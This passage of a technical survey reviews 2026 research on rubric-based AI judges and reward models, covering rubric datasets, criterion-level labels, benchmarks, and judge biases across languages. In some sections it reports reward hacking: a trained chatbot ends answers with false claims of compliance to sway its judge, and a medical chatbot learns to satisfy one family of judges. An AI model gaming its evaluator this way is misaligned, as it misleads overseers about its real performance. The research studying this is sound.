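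The team also measured what each step adds, using its own medical prompts:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, simple instructions | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference answer and rules | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

All three steps together add 5.3 points on HealthBench, much less than the 14.4-point gain from rewriting the older rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the older rubrics in 2025, so much of the 14.4-point gain probably comes from using newer, stronger models to rewrite them. The harder criteria made the largest difference on LLMEval-Med, a medical test that physicians validated.

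### What 30 criteria contain

A long rubric can repeat the same requirement several times. In the medical example in *RubricHub*, a patient recently had a cast removed after ankle surgery and asks why the foot turns red when it is on the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Four of them, together worth 38 points, require the explanation that gravity makes blood pool in the foot. The merging rule allows this because the four differ slightly in wording or detail.

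The last five criteria look like products of the third step. One requires the exact phrase "dependent rubor", another "vasomotor instability", and a third a disclaimer containing the sentence "I am an AI assistant". The other two prescribe a numbered list and a particular heading. The patient didn't ask for any of these. An answer that meets the first 25 criteria and none of the last five scores 186 out of 228, or 0.82.

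The same thing happens in the writing example. The user wants a list of activities for a training course, and the rubric requires exactly seven. These details presumably appeared in the better of the two excellent answers and not in the other. They distinguish the two answers, as instructed, but they are weak evidence of quality. A judge trained on such criteria would still learn to check whether an answer contains a phrase, but it would learn less about which criteria belong in a rubric. A model trained to write rubrics would learn to add arbitrary demands.

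To test how well existing models apply the criteria, the team compared the models' verdicts with people's on 940 criteria. A seven-billion-parameter model reached a kappa of 0.58, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.74. Models with up to 235 billion parameters reached at most 0.80. Small judges therefore have the most to gain from training on such verdicts.

Criteria that describe faults are harder for a judge to apply. Including them with negative weights lowered the trained chatbot's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which the team attributes to the judge's poor accuracy on them. Leaving them out is a sensible fix when the judge's scores are used as a reward, but a general-purpose judge still needs to handle them because users write criteria such as "Penalize invented sources".

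### Reusing the rubrics to train judges

*OpenRubrics* was the most convenient of these datasets for other judge developers because it already included response pairs and verdicts. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) count 35,600 examples in the dataset, most with at least seven criteria. They suspected that many of the criteria were redundant, so they deleted up to three at random from each training example and retrained a judge. Accuracy on held-out data was 95.65% with all the criteria, and the deletions never lowered it by more than 0.42 points.

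This is good evidence of redundancy in the data, but weaker evidence of it in harder cases. The *OpenRubrics* filter had already removed pairs that a model judged wrongly, so a judge may not need much help from the rubric on the remaining pairs.

*CDRRM* then rewrote the rubrics for 3,000 of the prompts. Qwen3-235B first examined each answer separately and had to quote the passage that supported every finding. It then used both sets of findings to write a short rubric covering only what explained the preference. A smaller model was trained on these examples to write rubrics.

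With its rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge scored 86.1% on RM-Bench. Earlier papers reported 72.4% and 79.9% for the same model without them. Training the judge on another 3,000 examples didn't raise its RM-Bench score (85.8%), but it raised the average over three benchmarks from 85.8% to 87.0%. The comparison with Rubric-RM isn't quite fair because the new rubric writer sees both answers. It can pick a winner first and then write criteria that favor it, the kind of bias that critics of such rubrics object to.

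The other datasets need more work before they can train a judge:

| Dataset | Original purpose | What applied the rubrics | Verdicts described as part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SedarEval | Testing chatbots, training a judge | People and a trained judge | Human scores for whole answers |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Rewards | GPT-4o mini | None |
| WildChecklists | Rewards | Qwen2.5-72B and programs | None |
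| OpenRubrics | Training a judge | A trained judge | The better answer in each pair |
| RubricHub | Rewards | gpt-oss-120B | None |

None of the five is described as including verdicts on individual criteria, although the reward projects produced them in large numbers. For WildChecklists, Viswanathan and colleagues spent about four days on eight high-end processors grading two answers to every prompt on each checklist item. The dataset they describe contains the prompts, checklists and checking programs, but not the grades. Developers who want such grades must repeat this work or turn to later projects such as ReVeR.

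## May to October 2026: recorded verdicts on single criteria

The OpenRubrics and Rubrics as Rewards data don't include verdicts on individual criteria, so they can't be used directly to train a judge to apply a rubric. If the only label is "B is better", a judge that misreads four of six criteria but still picks B counts as correct.

Three teams released data with criterion labels in 2026. All three used a language model to produce the labels, so the quality of the data depends on which answers they chose and how they caught wrong labels.

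### RUBRIC-ARROW: labels for existing answers

The simplest approach is to label answers that already exist. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) did this with the rubrics and answer pairs from OpenRubrics. GPT-5-mini judged each answer separately, writing an explanation and then "true" or "false" for every criterion. The judging instructions require an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion, but not to include every example listed after "such as".

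A hard rule counts three points and a principle one. The team kept a pair only if the preferred answer had the higher total.

The team used the data to fine-tune a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on ten tests rose from 57.3% to 69.3%, and reinforcement learning using only preferences then raised it to 73.1%. Fine-tuning changed both models, so the 12-point gain can't be attributed to the criterion labels alone.

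True-or-false labels often leave two answers with the same total. To separate them, the team replaced each verdict with the judge's confidence:

d = p(true) − p(false)

A criterion that the judge accepts with 90% probability contributes 0.8 times its weight, and one that it accepts with 55% probability contributes 0.1 times its weight. Using the judge's confidence this way resolved 98 of 140 ties correctly on InfoBench, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, it resolved 68 of 115 correctly, almost the same as the 67 for random numbers.

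### PointRubric: four new answers for every rubric

Xie and colleagues also started from OpenRubrics, but they generated new answers so that each rubric would have some answers that met all its criteria and some that met few. They sampled 3,000 prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite each rubric into two hard criteria worth three points each and four soft criteria worth one point each, for a maximum score of 10.

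The team checked 50 of the rewritten rubrics and found that 47 kept the original intent. In one failure, the prompt was for a browser game in the style of Rocket League, and the rewritten rubric no longer required the game's core mechanics.

Each prompt has four answers:

| Answer | Written by | Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-score | GPT-4o | Meet every criterion | 10.00 |
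| Unguided | GPT-4.1-nano | None, and no access to the rubric | 8.47 |
| Partial | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-nano | Meet about half the criteria | 6.39 |
| Low-score | GPT-4o | Sound authoritative but miss the question | 0.89 |

GPT-4o then labelled every finished answer on every criterion. This avoids the main weakness of the Feedback Collection, where each label was the score GPT-4 had been told to aim for. But GPT-4o had also written most of the answers. The team had tried GPT-5, which often refused to write bad answers on purpose.

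The sample contained 2,902 different prompts. The team dropped those where the full-score answer didn't get a 10, where the low-score answer got more than 3, or where no answer fell in between. After further checks, 1,042 prompts remained, with 4,168 answers and 25,008 labels.

This selection makes many labels easy to predict. Every full-score answer meets all six criteria, so a quarter of the labels are certain to be "yes". Low-score answers average less than one point, so at least 85% of their labels are "no". A judge could therefore get nearly half of the labels right without reading the criteria, by telling good answers from irrelevant ones.

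The other two kinds of answer give better practice. One prompt asks how to use an SBOM, a list of a program's components, to check whether a newly installed version differs from the current one. The answer explains how to compare two SBOMs and recommends tools. It scores 9, losing a point on a soft criterion for clearly labelled sections and a statement of limitations.

### Where people disagreed with GPT-4o

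Annotators from the research team labelled 100 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, producing 600 decisions to compare. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.9% of decisions when hard criteria were counted three times. Agreement was highest on facts and explicit constraints, while most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. Unweighted agreement is therefore probably below 90.9%.

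The 100 answers formed 50 pairs, and the human and GPT-4o labels favoured the same answer in 48 of them. Xie and colleagues had chosen only pairs with different GPT-4o scores, which left out the closest cases. They use GPT-4o's labels as a target rather than as the truth, to see whether a small model can replace an expensive one.

### RaR-Science-Static

The same team built a second set from 1,500 questions in RaR-Science, a dataset from Gunjal and colleagues. Each question has two answers, the original reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B. Each rubric has 6 to 11 criteria. GPT-4o produced about 22,550 labels for $14.53, so cost is no longer a good reason to omit criterion labels from a dataset.

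The team also treated each pitfall as something to avoid, so "yes" always means the answer complied with the rubric. The original data was ambiguous on this point.

In one example, a question gives the most probable speed of gas molecules and asks for the average time between collisions. The answer divides the average distance between collisions by the most probable speed instead of the average speed, so its result is about 13% too high. It fails the criterion on converting the speed, meets the other six and scores 0.77. The label on the failed criterion identifies the error in an answer that would look good from its total score alone.

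### What small judges learned from the labels

Xie and colleagues used both sets to test how closely small Qwen3 models could match GPT-4o. The simplest way to get a verdict is to have the model write one. Another way, which leaves the model unchanged, is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while reading).

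The PointRubric figures are accuracy scores in which each hard criterion counts three times. The science figures are macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" labels equally.

| Judge | PointRubric | RaR-Science-Static |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, written verdict | 0.518 | 0.443 |
| 1.7B, fine-tuned, written verdict | 0.902 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.875 | 0.835 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.888 | 0.609 |
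| 8B, fine-tuned, written verdict | 0.846 | 0.642 |
| 8B, probe | 0.914 | 0.864 |

On PointRubric, about 10,000 training labels were enough for the fine-tuned 1.7B model to beat its probe and the untrained 8B model. On the science data, the probe did far better than the fine-tuned model. PointRubric's uniform format may explain the difference, since every rubric has the same six slots and every prompt has the same four kinds of answer. But fine-tuning made the 8B model worse on PointRubric, so fine-tuning doesn't reliably help even there.

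Before fine-tuning, the 1.7B model far too often judged that an answer met a criterion. On the science data, 33.7% of its verdicts were a wrong "yes" and 4.2% were a wrong "no". For example, one criterion required an explanation of how fusion in stars turns mass into energy, and the model accepted an answer that said only that hydrogen becomes helium by nuclear fusion.

A probe needs little training data. It scored 0.805 when trained on 100 questions and 0.834 when trained on 1,000. But it gives no reasons for its verdicts, and its score fell to 0.741 on a larger test that added answers from two models absent from its training data.

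The judge that matched GPT-4o most closely wasn't the best one for training a chatbot. Using the 1.7B probe as the reward raised a chatbot's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. The 8B probe raised it only to 0.506, apparently because late in training it gave almost every answer full marks and so no longer separated better answers from worse ones. Written verdicts from the 8B model raised it to 0.594 but took 10.7 times as much judging time as the 1.7B probe.

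### ReVeR-Traces: rubrics written without seeing any answers

Before their October 2026 project ReVeR, Liu and Wang had both worked on OpenRubrics, which derives criteria by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), they argue that this method biases the rubric. A comparison shows only how the answers at hand differ, so it can miss a requirement that all of them meet or all of them break. In the Elm Street example, neither summary tells residents to run the cold tap, so comparing them would never suggest a criterion about it, and a third summary that did mention the tap would get no credit for it. Liu and Wang add that a model trained on such rubrics may learn to leave out the same kinds of requirement, even when it later sees only the prompt.

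WildChecklists, however, found that people preferred checklists written with sample answers in view to those written without them. Sample answers can show a rubric writer which mistakes are likely.

Liu and Wang built their data, ReVeR-Traces, in three steps:

1. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sees only the prompt. It works out what the user wants and how an answer could fail, then writes a rubric of hard rules and principles.
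2. The teacher judges the preferred and the rejected answer in separate sessions with the same rubric. It isn't told which answer people preferred, and it can run one Python program per answer.
3. The team compares the two scores with the recorded preference and keeps the pair if the preferred answer scored higher.

The authors call this label-blind because the preference label is used only to filter examples. The teacher never justifies a result it already knows. It also works from the same information the trained models will have, so they aren't trained to reproduce reasoning about something they can't see.

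The prompts and answers came from five preference datasets, including HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 passed the filter. Each of these supplies one rubric, with the reasoning behind it, and two judgments of single answers, for a total of 60,620 judgments. A rubric has 4.9 criteria on average, so the data contains roughly 300,000 verdicts on single criteria, about 12 times as many as PointRubric. Liu and Wang released the rubrics and judgments along with the trained models.

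### How ReVeR adds up the verdicts

A hard rule scores 0 or 1, and a principle scores a whole number from 0 to 100. The total is

S = h + sum(s) / (101·n)

Here h is the number of hard rules the answer meets, s is its score on each principle, and n is the number of principles. Perfect marks on every principle add 100/101, or about 0.99, slightly less than meeting one hard rule adds.

Suppose a user wants a birthday poem of exactly eight lines that names Ana and doesn't mention her age. The rubric lists these three requirements as hard rules, and warmth and originality as principles.

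| Poem | Hard rules met | Warmth | Originality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, eight dull lines | 3 | 20 | 10 | 3 + 30/202 = 3.15 |
| B, nine excellent lines | 2 | 100 | 100 | 2 + 200/202 = 2.99 |

Poem A wins, and would win even with zeros for warmth and originality. PointRubric's weights don't guarantee that the answer meeting more hard criteria wins. An answer that meets one hard criterion and all four soft ones gets 7 points, while one that meets both hard criteria and no soft ones gets 6.

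ReVeR's formula stops easy criteria from making up for a broken hard rule, but it makes the score depend heavily on which criteria the rubric writer labels as hard rules. If the writer gives that label to a minor preference, a response that ignores the preference can't make up for it with quality elsewhere. The formula also counts all hard rules equally, so a wrong line count lowers the score as much as a false statement.

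The principle scores are not very reliable at breaking ties on the hard rules. On the benchmarks that Liu and Wang used, 41% to 42% of pairs tied on those rules, and the average principle score favoured the better answer in only 58% to 59% of those pairs.

### Rules that code can check

Language models often miscount words and letters, so the teacher ran a program in 58.9% of its judgments. One test prompt requires a college recommendation with at least 15 uses of the letter p. For the trained ReVeR judge, a program counted 16 uses in one answer and 13 in the other, and the answers' total scores were 3.10 and 2.00, respectively.

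The comparison judge was Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It had the same rule in its rubric but could only read the answers. In every run it chose the answer with 13, and in one run it wrote that only this answer met the rule.

The same case also shows a limit of ReVeR. The rubric had a hard rule that any facts about the recommended college must be accurate. Both answers received the point for this rule, although neither named a college.

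Code can also protect against a chatbot that learns to sway its judge by claiming to have followed the instructions. After training with Rubric-ARM as the reward, a chatbot ended 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test by explicitly claiming that it had met the requirements, up from one before training. Under the strict scoring rule, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Chatbots trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims. A chatbot trained with Rubric-RM made only one, even though Rubric-RM also judges by reading alone, so the lack of code doesn't fully explain the problem.

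In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) tested how far code can replace a judge. They had language models turn every criterion into a Python function, even broad ones such as how convincing an argument is. The best programs picked the better answer 91% of the time on arguments and 75% on general helpfulness, compared with 76% and 62% for Qwen3-30B using the criteria in words. The programs' scores are the best of nine variants on each test, which favors the programs. On medical conversations, the best programs were right 53% of the time, close to guessing. The researchers also warn that a chatbot in training could learn to trigger the checks without doing what they were meant to measure.

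In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used code more selectively, for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as a time, a model extracts that value from the answer and code compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. A judge model handles the remaining criteria. To train this judge, the team had several strong models score each criterion and used the median as the label, which reduces the effect of any one model's errors.

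### What the preference filter lets through

The ReVeR-Traces filter, like those in OpenRubrics and RUBRIC-ARROW, checks only which answer wins, so a pair can pass with several wrong verdicts or with a rubric that omits an important requirement.

Failed programs are one likely source of wrong verdicts. In 17.2% of the judgments, the teacher's program crashed or ran out of time. The teacher could not try again, so it had to finish by reading the answer and mark any rule without enough evidence as not met. A bug could therefore lead the teacher to mark a word limit as not met when the answer had followed it, and the pair would stay in the data if its order was still right. The released judge can run three programs, so it can repair such errors, but its training examples contain no repairs.

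The filter also weakens the claim that answers don't influence the rubrics, because the answers affect which rubrics are kept, though not how they are worded. About 5% of all pairs failed the filter because the two answers tied. Some of the rubrics for those pairs may have described the task accurately, with both answers meeting them equally well.

Most rejected pairs (74.2%) failed because the teacher scored the wrong answer higher. Some of these were presumably the teacher's mistakes, and others may have been errors in the preference data. The filter kept 83.1% of pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, and 67.9% from HelpSteer3, where people supplied the preferences. It may therefore favour examples on which language models agree, although the HelpSteer3 pairs may also be harder.

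### Better at choosing, further from the experts

Liu and Wang trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the data, one to write rubrics and one to judge. Average accuracy on 11 sets of answer pairs rose from 57.0% to 68.1%, compared with 71.7% for the teacher and 66.3% for the larger Rubric-ARM. ReVeR did best on pairs where the better answer depends on following exact instructions, but it trailed Rubric-ARM by 14 points on a test of staying on topic.

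They also compared the rubrics with ones experts had written from the prompt alone. The F1 score combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on instruction-following prompts, ahead of Rubric-ARM at 23.6 and 34.9. This fits the argument about bias but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two systems had different teachers and base models, and experts who saw no answers are likely to write rubrics more like ReVeR's. A cleaner test would have one teacher write rubrics for the same prompts with and without seeing the answers.

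The authors then trained the rubric writer further with reinforcement learning. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the judge, using it, gave the preferred answer a higher total, and 0 if the totals were tied or in the wrong order.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answer pairs, average of 11 sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Match with expert rubrics, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert rubrics, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
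| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5% | 0.9% |

The one-point gain in accuracy is small, and the authors trained each model only once. The fall in agreement with experts is much larger. The rubric writer learned to write more principles because of how it was rewarded. Two answers often meet the same hard rules, and a rubric that leaves them tied earns no reward, whereas scores from 0 to 100 on principles rarely tie. Some of the lost criteria were explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and many of the new ones named general qualities such as accuracy.

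Part of the fall may come from how the test matches criteria. After reinforcement learning, the rubrics contained more criteria with examples in brackets, and the matching model was less likely to treat these as equivalent to an expert's. For the prompt "how to drink water", experts wanted practical details. The new rubric had a criterion for "actionable steps", with posture and breath control as examples, but the matching model didn't treat it as equivalent to the experts' criterion.

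## 2026: tests of generated rubrics and of the judges that apply them

A judge that uses a rubric can err because the rubric contains the wrong criteria or because the judge misapplies the right ones. Accuracy on answer pairs doesn't separate these errors. When Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, accuracy rose even as the rubrics became less like what experts would write. In 2026, several teams measured the two kinds of error separately, mostly using general models rather than judges trained on open datasets.

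### RubricBench

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the right criteria. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference collections, including HelpSteer3, and kept only pairs likely to mislead a judge. A pair qualified if, for example, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or sounded more confident.

Two annotators wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric, usually with four to six criteria. Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and with the human rubric.

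| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven general models were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the team picked pairs that fool judges. This selection also explains why some scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

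In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes a 3% rate ranks above one that asks for the rate.

Writing more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics per prompt to 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria from each human rubric.

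Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones, one by one. Rubrics written with the OpenRubrics method covered 47.5% of the human criteria, and 72.6% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. The team calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be valid criteria that the annotators left out.

The team tested two judges trained on judging data, FARE (54.5%) and Self-Taught Evaluator (44.3%), but only without rubrics. The results therefore can't show whether such training helps a judge use a good rubric.

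*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions. The paper's automatically built rubrics won 70% of their matches, compared with 40% for rubrics based on a model's own knowledge and 28% for human-written ones. These win rates don't measure how accurately a judge graded with each rubric.

### Methods that narrow the gap

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write criteria that describe good answers in general, such as clarity, when a judge needs criteria that separate two close answers. Their method, SVR, builds a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria. For each of 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a model proposes criteria that tell the better answer from the worse one. When a new prompt arrives, a small network selects criteria from the bank, and a judge compares the two answers on each:

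F = sum(α·w·z)

Here α is a criterion's relevance to the prompt, w is its general importance, and z is the result of the comparison. z starts at 1 if only the first answer meets the criterion, at −1 if only the second does, and at 0 otherwise. The judge's preference on that criterion then adds or subtracts 0.25. The first answer wins if F is positive.

Training adjusts α and w so that the preferred answers win. The team then looks for pairs the method still gets wrong or barely gets right, has a model write more near-misses for those prompts, and adds criteria that separate them.

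With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for human ones. Most of the gain depends on the learned weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when all the selected criteria counted equally. With the same bank, four other general models scored between 77.4% and 82.4% as judges.

On 26.8% of the pairs, either SVR or the human rubrics led to the right verdict, but not both. SVR also remained behind the human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

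SVR's training data and some of RubricBench's pairs came from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but SVR may still have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer. SVR averaged 87.2% across the categories of three broader benchmarks, practically the same as the judge without a rubric (87.0%), though those benchmarks left less room for improvement.

The team also tested Rubric-ARM, a rubric writer and judge trained together, which scored 48.6% on RubricBench. Replacing its judge with gpt-oss-120B raised the score to 52.0%, still below the 59.0% that gpt-oss-120B reached with its own rubrics. Rubric-ARM's rubrics therefore seem to account for much of its low score.

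In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations, each time giving it the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations as examples. For each conversation, a small general-purpose model then scored a physician-written answer twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' own.

The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 without examples, 0.466 with randomly chosen examples and 0.545 with similar ones. Fine-tuning the rubric writer on physicians' rubrics gave a correlation of only 0.457. With similar examples, the share of physicians' criteria that the rubrics missed fell from 56% to 41%, but the rubrics became more repetitive. One rubric, for example, adds points for urging a transfer to hospital and separately deducts points for not urging one. The method also needs a library of expert rubrics for the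 same kind of prompt.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) creates a rubric for each prompt using sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and a judge applies them to the samples. A criterion's edge is the share of strong-model answers that meet it minus the share of weak-model answers that do. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria for requirements and faults that the draft misses. It then deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

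The team used the rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. On four benchmarks, the average correlation rose from 0.359 for the first drafts to 0.428 after two rounds of additions and deletions, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. On RubricBench, Rubricon chose the preferred answer in only 59.8% of pairs, even though the team excluded pairs without clearly different scores.

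The rubric writer trained on OpenRubrics averaged about 0.17 on the same four benchmarks. It is much smaller than GPT-5.1 and received only the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training data.

Criteria chosen by how they behave on sample answers may not fit the task. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected criteria that separated sample answers well and that different judges applied consistently, but 17.84% of these didn't fit the task. Checking the criteria's meaning before selection removed the ones that didn't fit and raised the average accuracy of two general models on 750 RubricBench pairs from 49.0% to 49.9%.

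### Judges checking one criterion at a time

Even with human rubrics, the best judges on RubricBench got about 15% of pairs wrong. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets. The judge noted that the second answer didn't provide one, but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

Qian and colleagues tested this skill by editing correct answers to break one known criterion. Two general models identified the broken criterion and no others in 26.8% and 33.9% of cases. The figures are low partly because one wrong verdict anywhere in the rubric counts as a failure. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right on 90% of single criteria would get every verdict right on a ten-criterion rubric only about 35% of the time.

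Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges' verdicts on single criteria in much longer texts. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 cases from research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 from the logs of coding agents, which average 49,400. Each case pairs one output with one human-written criterion. Two groups of annotators independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.81). The team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

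The team tested 18 general models and no dedicated judges. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output meets and its accuracy on criteria that the output doesn't meet. A judge that always outputs "yes" therefore gets 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
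| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open weights) | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open weights) | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models were about as accurate as individual annotators. For models small enough to train cheaply as judges, the logs leave the most room for improvement. PointRubric's audit also found high agreement between people and a strong model, but on much shorter answers.

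Judge models sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case based on a real log, a coding assistant had to keep its system prompt secret. It refused to reveal a password-like key, but quoted the hidden rule against revealing the key. The judge passed the response because the assistant had protected the key.

The strongest Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on logs. Combining verdicts from different models might therefore catch many errors, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes from the same model, which helped mainly up to three to five votes.

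The judge's set-up also affected accuracy. A prompt demanding complete compliance, tested on a fifth of the cases, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Checking four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on the logs, often by more than ten points, but had only a small effect on reports.

The team removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so these scores don't cover such criteria. Users' own rubrics will contain some of them.

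### Predicting verdicts without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether judges rely too much on the wording of a criterion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model from 2024, judged four chatbots' answers to HealthBench's medical prompts. The team then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The verdicts were also predictable on ResearchRubrics, a set of non-medical research questions.

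This shows that the text of a criterion reveals a lot about the verdict, but not that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A weak chatbot will usually fail "names the correct drug and dose" and pass "uses polite language", so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone.

HealthBench also has criteria that describe faults, such as failing to tell a patient to call for help. Most decent answers don't have a given fault, so the correct verdict is usually "no". This may be partly why words such as "fail" and "not" predicted negative verdicts. A clearer test would be to train the same classifier on human verdicts and check whether they are less predictable than the judge's.

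Bagaria and colleagues recognized that differences in difficulty between criteria could explain the result, so they ran two more tests. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to break it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge's verdict changed in the right direction 37.7% of the time, changed in the wrong direction 17.8% of the time, and stayed the same 44.4% of the time. Random verdicts would change in the right direction 25% of the time, so the judge did poorly, and differences in difficulty can't explain why. Some of the failures may come from Mistral-7B's answers, although the team inspected the pairs.

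In the second test, the answer stayed the same and the criterion was reversed. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. These figures are harder to interpret because a "no" to both versions can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". For Gemma, the verdict was "no" to both versions in 82.4% of cases.

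The tests are good evidence against using this model as a judge, but they don't show that stronger models, or judges trained on criterion labels, have the same weakness.

### The same answers in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using human translations. It tested four reward models and four judges that score from 1 to 5. One of the 1-to-5 judges was M-Prometheus, trained on open multilingual data, and the other three were general models.

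All eight judges gave significantly different scores to different languages, and their average scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, even though models usually understand them less well.

Tests with answer pairs can't detect whether a judge scores some languages higher than others, because a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer still ranks those answers correctly. The problem appears when developers use one cut-off for all languages. The share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though accuracy on pairs was mostly above 90%. In one example, an answer accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech. A reward model gave the English version −4.51, which failed the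 cut-off, and the Ukrainian version 3.57, which passed.

The reward models gave higher scores in languages whose text they predicted less well, but this explained only part of the difference in scores. Two later general models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same bias, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

Adjusting the scores for each language reduced the difference in pass rates by 60.9% on average. But mixing languages could defeat the adjustment. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the more lenient English cut-off let through 75% of the answers instead of the intended 50%.

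M-Prometheus and MR3 reported their multilingual results mostly as accuracy on pairs, which would miss this bias. A judging dataset could help by including the same answer in several languages with the same score.

### Judges related to the models they grade

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours models related to its own teacher. For instance, a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts might prefer chatbots that also learned from GPT-4. This matters for open judges because many of their datasets contain verdicts from a single company's models.

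These studies' closest evidence on preference leakage is indirect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the general model Doubao-mini supplied the reward for training a medical chatbot. After training, a judge from the same family as Doubao-mini was more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On nearly half of the physician-written criteria, it passed the chatbot's answer and DeepSeek didn't, up from about a quarter before training. The chatbot had apparently learned to satisfy one family of judges. But this isn't a test of preference leakage, because nobody had trained these judges on a teacher's verdicts.

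Kim and colleagues' later judge adopted some of the standards of its teacher, GPT-4, but that doesn't prove that it favours models related to GPT-4. Researchers could test this by training copies of one judge on the same answers, with verdicts from a different teacher for each copy. They could then compare each copy's verdicts with human labels, both for chatbots related to its teacher and for unrelated ones.

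### Whether better verdicts train better chatbots

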